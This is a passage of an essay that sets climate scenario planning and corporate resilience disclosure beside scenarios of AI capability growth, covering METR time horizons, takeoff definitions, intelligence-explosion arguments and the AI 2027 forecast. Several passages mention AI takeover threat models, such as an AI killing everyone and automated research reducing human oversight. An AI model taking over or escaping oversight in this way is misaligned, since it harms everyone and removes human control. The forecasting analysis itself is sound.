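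RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) reports a later round that used a different test. The analysts took 200 futures in which rainfall declined and, for each, added up the cost of supplying water and of any shortages over 35 years. They counted the plan as a failure in any future where the total passed $3.75 billion, 20% more than the agency would pay if all its assumptions came true. In one future the total reached $5.3 billion, including $1.9 billion for shortages.

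| Plan | Futures costing more than $3.75 billion, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Keep to the 2005 plan | Nearly 120 |
| Keep to it, but add measures if reserves fall | About 30 |
| Add every improvement at once | Almost none |

The expensive futures tended to combine much less rain, severe climate effects on imported water, and less water seeping naturally into the groundwater basin. Under the second plan in the table, the agency would invest in efficiency and capture more storm water if its surplus of supply over demand, averaged over five years, fell below a set level. That rule alone removed about three-quarters of the failures.

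The agency expected local measures to cost less than imported water, so acting early would save money as well as reduce risk, and the main obstacles were staff time and local politics. An oil company would seldom find that its safest strategy was also its cheapest. All these figures come from a simulation by the people who promote the method. The longer analysis, RAND's *Preparing for an Uncertain Future Climate in the Inland Empire*, also compares strategies in a model. This can show that the plan improved against the chosen futures, but not that the region later had more water than it would have had otherwise.

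### Deciding in advance when to switch

The Inland Empire's updating rule is a simple adaptive plan. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a fuller version called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, then map which measures could replace it at that point and which would no longer be possible. The finished plan has a first step, a signpost to watch, and a trigger, the signpost reading at which the organisation switches to the next measure.

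The trigger has to leave enough time to complete the next measure. Suppose the city's old wall is safe until the sea has risen by 50 cm, and a higher one takes 15 years to build. The city decides to start building when the sea has risen by 35 cm.

| Rise per year | Sea reaches 35 cm | New wall ready | Old wall fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | Year 70 | Year 85 | Year 100 |
| 10 mm | Year 35 | Year 50 | Year 50 |
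| 20 mm | Year 17.5 | Year 32.5 | Year 25 |

The trigger works in the first two futures. In the third, the new wall is seven and a half years late. If the city starts at 20 cm instead, the wall will be just in time for the fastest rise, but in the slowest future it will be finished 45 years before it is needed. The city could also track how fast the sea is rising, and start at once if the rise exceeded 15 mm a year for five years running. That would give earlier warning, but a few unusual years could cause a false alarm.

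The AI developer that waited for the first doubling in capability before starting on its safeguards was also using a trigger, and that trigger came too late in two of the three scenarios. A safety plan that gives a trigger but not how long the response takes omits the figure readers need most.

Planners can sometimes respond faster by doing part of the work beforehand. Israel's government asked for help choosing between developing its own deep-water gas fields and building terminals to import liquefied gas. After testing four strategies, the analysts advised it to develop the fields and prepare for the terminals without completing them. Lempert says the exercise helped coalition ministers with very different priorities discuss the question. They did not have to agree on future gas prices, because the analysis had shown that most of the difference between the strategies depended on one ratio,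 the cost of imported gas to that of domestic gas.

Monitoring seems harder to establish than testing. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California began stress-testing its long-term plan with these methods in 2010. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, an analysis finished in early 2020 still described the approach to monitoring as "nascent".

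### The price, the range and the unexpected

Robust decision making takes more work than a forecast. Lempert and colleagues conceded in 2004 that the conventional approach uses less computing and is probably more useful where there are few ways to hedge. Computing has become much cheaper since then, and there are lighter versions of the method. Groves, Bloom and colleagues (2013), in *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans*, tried a simplified version in the foothills of California's Sierra Nevada. They still found that, even with new supplies, the eastern part of the area could run into trouble in conditions only slightly drier than the historical record. The larger expense is probably the model itself. Water agencies already had models of reservoirs and demand, but an organisation without a model would have to build one before testing anything.

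A more serious objection is that the analysts choose which futures to include. The 2004 essay says that its approach is in many respects more subjective than the conventional one, and that a critical reader should ask which plausible models, values and strategies the analysts neglected. This choice especially affects the counts of failures. Suppose a water plan fails whenever rainfall drops by more than 10%. If the analysts spread their futures evenly between no drop and a 20% drop, the plan fails in half of them. If they extend the range to 40%, the same plan fails in three-quarters.

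For the same reason, "nearly 120 out of 200" does not mean that the Inland Empire's plan had a 60% chance of failing. The analysts had left out every future in which rainfall held steady or rose. Many readers would still take it as a 60% chance, the misreading Schneider warned about. The statement that the plan breaks when rainfall drops by more than 10% is safer to publish than any count, because it stays true however widely the analysts search. The definition of failure needs the same scrutiny, because far fewer futures would have counted as failures if the agency had been willing to pay $5 billion.

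Running more futures also does not test a plan against events that the model cannot represent, so even thousands of simulated futures may cover only the same few concerns. Lempert cites a survey of 22 scenario studies in which none of those that used simulation models considered surprise. An American commission that warned of a terrorist attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 before it happened reviewed 20 national security studies and found that all of them extrapolated from existing concerns.

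Analysts can add a surprise by hand if somebody thinks of it. Before the Arab Spring made the question urgent, analysts in the Israeli study asked what would happen if Egypt stopped supplying gas, and found that the ranking of the four strategies stayed the same. The model did not include Egyptian politics, so a person had to suggest this scenario.

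## Did companies' climate resilience disclosures tell readers anything?

The Inland Empire analysts could tell the water agency under which conditions its plan would fail. Few companies have told investors anything as useful about their strategies under climate change. The largest recent review used software to search the reports of 3,814 public companies and found nothing on resilience for about nine in ten.

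### How many companies disclosed resilience

The TCFD reviewed 1,126 companies for 2018 and found that 9% disclosed information about the resilience of their strategy. When the TCFD disbanded in October 2023, the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards most countries use, took over the reviews. Its *Progress on Corporate Climate-related Disclosures* (2024) reports that 11% of 3,814 companies disclosed this information in fiscal year 2023. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Climate-related Disclosures by U.S.-based and Other Companies* gives 9% for fiscal year 2022.

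| Fiscal year | Companies reviewed | Disclosed resilience | Disclosed at least one of the TCFD's eleven items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,126 | 9% | – |
| 2022 | 1,365 | – | 90% |
| 2022 | 3,814 | 9% | 73% |
| 2023 | 3,814 | 11% | 82% |

The 2018 and 2022 figures don't establish that nothing improved, because the later sample is more than three times as large and probably includes many companies with less experience of climate reporting. The two rows for 2022 show how much the sample matters. The figure was 90% among companies that had reported in each of three years, according to Morrison (2023) in *Climate Disclosure (TCFD) Update*, and 73% in the wider sample. It is safer to compare items within one sample, and on that comparison resilience came last of the eleven items in both 2022 and 2023.

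The count also says little about quality. The IFRS Foundation used software that Bloomberg had developed for the TCFD, which went through 26,637 English-language reports for 2023 looking for passages that appeared to match each item. The foundation states plainly that it did not design the review to assess quality. Consider two invented statements from the oil company:

> We tested our strategy against scenarios of 2°C and 4°C and consider it resilient.

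> In our late-policy scenario, oil sells for $35 a barrel by 2040. We cannot pay our interest if oil sells below $45, so we will not approve any new field that costs more than $30 a barrel.

A search for statements about resilience could reasonably count both, although a reader can check only the second.

Many more companies used scenarios than wrote about them. In a 2019 TCFD survey, 56% of 198 respondents said their companies used scenarios to form strategy, and another 19% were developing or starting to use them. In a questionnaire from CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from companies, 50% of 2,514 companies gave a similar answer. Companies that answer climate surveys are probably more likely than others to use scenarios, so the gap between 56% and the 9% that disclosed resilience in the 2018 review overstates how much companies left undisclosed. But even if only a quarter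 of the 1,126 companies in that review used scenarios, and every company that disclosed resilience was among them, 64% of the users would have published nothing about the result.

### Why resilience came last

Companies told the TCFD that they struggled to develop scenarios relevant to their business, find suitable data, quantify the risks and describe their resilience. The news site edie reports that 90% of about 200 companies in a TCFD survey called scenario analysis somewhat or very difficult.

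Apart from resilience, most TCFD disclosures cover things a company already knows or can measure. It can describe which board committee oversees climate risk, and it can calculate emissions using established methods. The share of companies disclosing emissions rose by ten percentage points in 2023, to 63%, while the share disclosing resilience rose by two. IAS Plus' *TCFD publishes its 2023 status report* (2023) lists rises of 24 to 26 points for disclosure of climate risks, board oversight and targets.

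Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, since a company that already uses scenarios has done much of the hard work. Almost half of the preparers in the TCFD's survey worried about confidentiality. Companies also have a motive they are unlikely to admit in a survey: an honest disclosure might show, for example, that their strategy fails in two of the four scenarios. Some silence is legitimate. The TCFD asked only for material information, and a software company may have judged that climate would hardly affect it. The count does not distinguish that company from one with something to hide.

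### What the published analyses left out

The TCFD's complaint about "half a story" covered more than missing strategies. Many disclosures gave no assumptions or pathways, and they often omitted company-specific information, such as possible changes to the business model.

EY, a consultancy that sells advice on such reports, comes closest to measuring narrative and quantitative disclosure separately. Most of the companies it examined discussed their assumptions in general terms, but only 50% disclosed quantitative results, and 35% used the analysis to assess their resilience. If both percentages refer to the same sample, at least 30% of the companies that published figures did not explain what those figures meant for their strategy, which they could have done without further modelling.

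The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) required premium-listed companies, those with the London Stock Exchange's most demanding type of listing, to report against the TCFD recommendations for accounting periods beginning on or after 1 January 2021. It then reviewed 171 of the first annual reports. Board Agenda (2022) reports that 81% of the companies said their disclosures were consistent with seven key recommendations, but that the FCA found very limited detail in several of these reports and considered taking action. The gaps were often in quantitative detail. According to edie's *Has the UK's TCFD mandate improved corporate climate reporting?*, scenario analysis was the most common gap.

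The rules later reached smaller companies. In January 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British regulator of company reporting and audit, reviewed the first compulsory climate reports from large private companies and from companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms. The law required them to analyse the resilience of their business model under different climate scenarios. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, noted that several gave no scenario analysis and others gave analysis that was not specific enough to the company.

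### Measuring vague language

A regulator reading reports by hand can cover only a few dozen or a few hundred, so researchers have tried to cover more by training language models. In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold (2021) adapted the language model BERT to climate text and used the result, ClimateBERT, to analyze the disclosures of companies that had declared support for the TCFD. In the later version of the paper, written with Nicolas Webersinke, they concluded that this support was "mostly cheap talk" and that companies cherry-picked, reporting mainly information that was not material.

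*Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same four researchers, analysed a larger set of 14,584 annual reports that companies in the MSCI World share index published between 2010 and 2020. The researchers measured cheap talk by comparing the numbers of imprecise and precise climate commitments. For example, "We will cut emissions from our refineries by 40% by 2030" is precise, and "we strive to reduce our footprint" is not. A report with 14 imprecise commitments out of 20 would score 0.7 on a simple version of the measure.

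Bingler and colleagues found that only targeted climate engagement, in which investors press particular companies directly, was associated with lower levels of cheap talk. The study's design can't show that engagement caused the difference, because investors may choose to engage with companies already under pressure to be specific. In a 2022 draft, Leippold, Bingler and colleagues wrote that voluntary disclosure frameworks remained susceptible to cheap talk.

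The measure also suits commitments better than resilience. It is fair to demand precision about what a company itself will do, but a scenario describes what might happen in the world. The TCFD advised companies to describe distant effects in broad ranges, and penalising all vagueness would push them back towards figures as exact as a $1.27 billion profit in 2040. A fairer test would check for precision about the company's assumptions, breaking points and planned responses, and allow rough answers about everything else.

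### Did compulsory reporting work better?

The British figure of 81% can't be compared directly with the global figure of 11%, because the first is based on what companies claimed about seven items and the second on what software detected for one. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that European companies had the highest rates of alignment with the TCFD in the 2024 count. This is consistent with the idea that regulation helps, but European companies may also have faced more pressure from investors and customers, and they might have led without any rules.

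Mandatory disclosure at least gets companies to report. Most of the AIM and private companies in the FRC's selection were preparing climate disclosures for an outside audience for the first time, and it seems unlikely that all of them would have done so voluntarily. The FRC examined 25 premium-listed companies in the first compulsory year and called the results "a significant step forwards". Yet several companies left out the resilience analysis even when the law required it, so the law had the least effect on the most informative item.

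A cleaner test would compare companies just above a law's size threshold with companies just below it, before and after the law took effect. None of the reviews or text studies above does this for resilience disclosures.

### Plans or only texts

There is even less evidence that disclosure changed what companies did. In a November 2020 review, before the British rule began, the FRC found little sign in companies' reports that climate considerations were influencing business models and strategy, according to Linklaters' *FRC review*. Some companies had set goals such as net zero without making clear how they would track progress. A company may change its plans without mentioning it in its reports, but the review hardly supports the hope that writing about climate risk would by itself change strategy.

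That 56% told the TCFD they used scenarios in forming strategy suggests the opposite. But this figure is self-reported, and a company can "use" a scenario by attaching it to a decision it has already made. As an outside check, Bingler and colleagues found that "cheap talk", or vague reporting, goes with higher emissions. This doesn't show whether precise reports improve companies' conduct or better-run companies write more precise reports.

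### What the regime achieved

Part of the case for the regime is that disclosures should improve over time. A company that has never built a scenario will write a poor first disclosure, and the FRC expected the AIM and private companies to improve. The data that companies give CDP show signs of learning. In 2025, 87% of 10,413 companies answered at least four-fifths of the questions that match the new international climate standard, up from 83% in 2024, according to CDP (2026). Scenario analysis seems to lag there too. In an earlier edition, CDP reported that only half of the companies had answered at least half of the questions on scenarios and resilience. Questionnaire answers are also weaker evidence than a published account, and the companies that respond to CDP have chosen to take part.

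Investors began to ask for more specific information. By 2020 Climate Action 100+, a group of 450 investors with $40 trillion in assets, was engaging with 160 of the most carbon-intensive companies and developing a common framework for comparing them. This matters more given the study that linked direct engagement to less cheap talk. A disclosure may be most useful as a starting point for questions, since an investor who can read the assumptions can challenge them. Many investors still lacked the information to do this. The Financial Stability Board (2023) reported that 62% of asset managers named information from public companies as their biggest challenge.

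The most lasting success of scenario analysis is that it became part of a reporting standard. In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), part of the IFRS Foundation, issued IFRS S2, which requires companies to disclose their climate resilience and to base the assessment on scenario analysis. By January 2026, 21 jurisdictions had adopted the board's standards on a voluntary or mandatory basis, with reporting start dates between 2024 and 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). In August 2026, S&P Global reported that the ISSB planned to require scenario analysis for nature-related risks as well.

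Nobody has yet shown that the new standard produces better resilience disclosures. Girella (2026), in *Insight*, examined 152 reports that cite the ISSB's standards, but she studied emerging practices rather than technical quality and left coverage of the core content for later work.

### Looser rules

Governments and standard setters have also suspended or eased some disclosure requirements. The US Securities and Exchange Commission issued a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 and suspended it the following month while a court reviewed it. In September 2025 the ISSB approved changes to make IFRS S2 easier to adopt. The changes S&P Global (2025) describes mostly concern emissions, such as no longer requiring companies to report some indirect ones, and don't affect scenario analysis. In Canada, a survey of 217 companies in Mondaq (2025) suggested that climate reporting may not have grown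 that year.

IFRS S2 drops the TCFD's shared scenario of 2°C or lower and requires companies to choose scenarios relevant to their circumstances. This may produce analyses that fit each business better, but investors comparing two oil producers can no longer expect to find a 2°C or lower scenario in both reports.

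## What would slow, fast or discontinuous growth in AI capability look like?

The scenario that companies shared before the new climate standard dropped it was easy to state, because everybody measures warming in degrees. AI capability has no such unit. One person who predicts fast progress may mean that models will improve every few months, while another may mean that the world economy will double in a year. A developer that claims its safety plan would survive fast growth therefore tells readers very little unless it specifies a measure and a rate.

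### Speed as a doubling time

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed a widely used measure of AI capability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers timed experts on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

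If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/d), which is 3.3 for seven months and 8 for four. In January 2026, METR removed flawed tasks from its collection and added longer ones, and the estimated speed changed. The new figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and a summary of it, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The last row comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's estimate of 4 months and Lifland's of 4.5.

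| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon in mid-2028 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, old tasks | About 7 months | 3.3× | Under 3 weeks of work |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6× | 6 weeks |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9× | 4 months |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10× | 10 months |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17× | 3 years |
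| Forecasters' view, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6× to 8× | 3 to 6 months |

The last column extrapolates from the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, continuing each pace for 30 months and assuming a 40-hour week. Depending on the pace, "the trend continues" can therefore mean a model that does three weeks of work on its own or three years of it.

The rows for 109 and 89 days cover the same period, so the difference comes from the tasks. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

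The newest figures are even less reliable. METR says in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because a model that passes nearly all the tasks could have a horizon of any length beyond them. METR also measures some models late and skips others, so a steady trend can look like a jump in the published figures.

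*METR time horizons now 10x year* forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour worked in practice tasks) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The logic is reasonable, since a share that is already large cannot grow tenfold. But in April, Kokotajlo and colleagues found that newly measured models were still following the fast trend.

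Epoch AI, a research institute, instead uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one point more than Opus 4.7. It estimates that the index rises about 15 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, a relationship that has stayed close to a straight line over many such increases. Steady progress adds points to this index but multiplies the hours on METR's measure, so a chart of the index would climb evenly while a chart of the hours would curve sharply upwards, even if both described the same models.

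### Smooth on one measure, sudden on another

The best-known definition of slow growth is based on world economic output. It comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who long defended the gradual view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas output growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

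Steady AI progress can produce a startling result on this measure. The hypothetical figures below are based on an argument in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*. Suppose AI can perfectly replace human workers, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
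| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, yet growth in total output rises from 2% to 100% within four years. The example also just about meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Total output almost doubles between years 0 and 4, and only then doubles in a single year. A little growth in human output would take the four-year increase past double.

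Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that economic output might grow at an ordinary rate until an AI destroyed humanity. If he is right, economic figures would give no warning, which would make them a poor signpost for a safety plan even if the definition is clear.

Thresholds can also turn smooth progress into a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the speed of crossing the Atlantic as an example. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, two airmen flew across at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine flew at about 30 miles an hour, the speed of the record liner of 1909. But they did not have the range to fly the 1,600 miles until 1919, so sixteen years of improvement appeared in the crossing record all at once.

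The capability thresholds in a safety framework may work the same way. Suppose that making a pathogen takes twenty difficult steps and that each new model can guide a novice through two more of them. The first nine models would fail a test of the whole task and the tenth would pass, but evaluators who counted the steps could see the threshold approaching. Grace makes this point about intercontinental missiles, arguing that anyone who compared the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted that delivery speeds would leap once rockets had the range.

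Progress in AI capability can be gradual and still too fast to handle. In Tom Davidson's economic model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. Progress is continuous throughout, but a government that started on a law at the 20% point and needed four years to pass and apply it would be too late.

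### How large a jump counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend would suggest, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. A moderate discontinuity arrives 10 to 100 years early, and a large one at least 100 years early. A discontinuity is robust if, in the researchers' judgment, it clearly departs from the past trend.

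Grace and her colleagues studied 37 technological trends and found ten jumps that were both large and robust. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half as effective as TNT by weight to twice as effective. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. Five more jumps were robust but moderate in size. In another 48 cases, the past trend was too unclear for the departure from it to be remarkable. Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgments.

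Applying this definition to AI requires converting a sudden gain in capability into months of progress. If capability doubles every d months, a gain by a factor of J equals d × log₂(J) months. A jump in time horizon from 1 hour to 16 hours is four doublings, which equals 28 months on the seven-month trend and just under a year on the 89-day trend. Even a moderate discontinuity on the slower trend would require about 17 doublings at once, a gain of more than 100,000-fold.

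Those limits suit bridges and ships, but they are far too high for a safety plan. A developer that needs six months to build its safeguards will not have them ready in time if capability jumps by more than six months of progress. It would make more sense to measure a jump against the time needed to build safeguards than against a century.

The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the trend before it. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing exponentially, it arrived about 400 years early. But warships of the period had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a particular date, here the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the curve, and it apparently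 took forty years for anyone to build a bigger ship.

### Could automated research cause a jump?

Much of the disagreement about AI concerns the same choice between exponential growth and something steeper. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that AI progress could speed up dramatically if AI systems did the research needed to build their successors. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean years' worth of advances arriving in months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for capability that reaches infinity in finite time.

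In the version that Chan and colleagues consider most urgent, progress comes from software alone. Better AI systems act as a larger research workforce, which produces still better systems, but discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between these effects depends on r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r is 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

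Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The average of the underlying figures implies that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

This calculation assumes full automation and no other obstacle, and r is uncertain. The 90% ranges for two of the three estimates extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the estimates leave out some kinds of improvement, which would make r too low.

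Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or more computing power. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at 1, because both have recently been tripling each year;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, which nobody has measured well;
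- how much capability grows when algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown quantity must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic engineers reported that an AI model made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated, which would make the true figure even lower. But they also think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

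The gap between 9% and 15% depends heavily on how quickly algorithms are improving, so it may be less reassuring than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that speed. The table repeats their calculation with four of them, holding everything else fixed.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% |
| 3× (the value they used) | 15% |
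| 3.5× | 13% |
| 10× | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. The estimates cover different parts of model development, and research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the requirement again. So the table shows only that nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how far AI is from the threshold, not that AI has crossed it. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, because those figures would narrow the range of estimates.

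The main arguments against a sudden jump concern bottlenecks. AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two equally expensive stages and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 to 55, so the run becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that stage became free, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a limited gain like this a growth spurt. For several months, it could look like the beginning of an explosion.

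Experiments also need computing power. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they do. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, but these can be misleading about what will work at full scale.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how this affects the mathematics of growth. Economists often write the growth rate of capability A as kA^r, where r is an exponent, not the research return above. If r is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result partly reflects the choice of formula. If capability instead grows at a rate of A × log(A), it eventually exceeds any exponential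 but remains finite at every date.

He emphasises generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to its successor. If that is always three months, there are only eight generations in two years, and eight finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. This is a stronger argument against the most extreme growth curves than against danger, because each of the eight improvements could still be larger than the last.

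The acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, it is more likely in work that computers can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. A safety plan that assumes one speed for all capabilities would handle this badly, because hacking ability could pass its threshold a year early while biological knowledge kept to the old schedule.

Evidence for faster growth strengthened during 2026. By Anthropic's own ratings, cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of its research that AI carried out with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80%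 of the current acceleration.

For comparison, in an August 2025 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's estimate uses a different measure and is for a doubling rather than a tripling, but it came three years before that deadline. A doubling of speed is not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, but it would still halve the time a developer has to prepare.

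### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known scenario built on automated research is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, leading to an intelligence explosion. In one ending, AI kills everyone by the mid-2030s. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. *AI 2027* meets the TCFD's definition of a scenario because it describes a path as well as an end point.

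The date in the title of *AI 2027* was also a problem from the start. By the time of publication, its lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Readers could easily mistake the most likely year for the expected one.

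Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, called the scenario a work of fiction, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on an article in The Guardian. In the same report, Malcolm Murray, an expert in AI risk management, said that AI would need many more practical skills for such a future, and that the inertia of the real world would delay a complete transformation of society.

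People who had worked on the forecasting behind the story criticised it. FutureSearch (2025), which helped to write the timelines forecast, had expected AI to take about three times as long to become a superhuman programmer as the other forecasters did. In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced its model and moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. According to *AI Futures Model* (2025), this was largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research beforehand.

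The new model still relied on METR's time horizons, a method that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote had "huge weaknesses" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon would be enough to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upwards, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

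| When | Milestone | What the team forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median is 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI replaces a company's programmers | 3 to 5 years later than in the old model |
| April 2026 | AI replaces a company's programmers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI replaces a company's researchers | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
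| November 2026 | AI replaces a company's researchers | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

The team's assessment of the scenario changed too. Around the turn of the year, Kokotajlo wrote that events seemed to be moving somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. In November, he and his colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. To their credit, they published each revision, including those that made the original look wrong.

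Others also revised their views in November. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano, a longtime gradualist, now expected very rapid progress and thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. It puts the chance of AI replacing a company's researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that some people were overreacting to METR's report.

### Which of these could developers share?

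A developer that adopted *AI 2027* as its test scenario in April 2025 would have had to reconsider the scenario's dates three times in twenty months. A vivid story can also draw attention away from other causes of equally fast growth. *AI 2027* would be more useful without its dates, as an account of how automated research might reduce human oversight.

Christiano's definition is precise, but nobody can apply it until the world economy has doubled, which is much too late to learn that a safety plan was too slow. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is more useful as a signpost than as a scenario, because it specifies when growth would become self-reinforcing but not what would happen next.

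A common set of growth scenarios seems the most promising option. A regulator could ask every developer to test its plan against a doubling time of seven months, a doubling time of three months, and a jump worth a year of progress. The two doubling times are close to the slowest and fastest that METR has reported, but the jump is an arbitrary choice that the regulator would have to defend. Nobody would need to assign a probability to any of the three. Readers could compare developers because all of them would use the same scenarios, whereas climate investors struggled to compare companies that each picked their own 2°C pathway.

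METR's tasks no longer measure the best models well, so the shared unit might fail just when growth became fastest. A single overall speed would also hide a narrow jump in hacking or biology, so developers would have to apply the test to each dangerous capability separately.

The 2°C scenario was also based on an international agreement. Governments have no comparable agreement on the growth of AI, but they could make one. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limits on how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and Ord mentions monthly speed limits. If governments agreed on such a limit, developers could report how their plans would perform at the limit and if a competitor exceeded it.

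Until then, *Quickly, There's No Time* suggests, as a rough rule, that a plan is inadequate if it assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

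## What do AI developers and their regulators disclose or require now?

No regulator has yet given AI developers a common set of growth scenarios, so each company decides how much to say about the pace it expects. Readers of a company's safety plan need to know what growth path it assumes, what it will do if that assumption is wrong, and whether it quantifies either. Google DeepMind has explained its assumed growth path more carefully than its main rivals have.

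### Smooth in inputs, not in time

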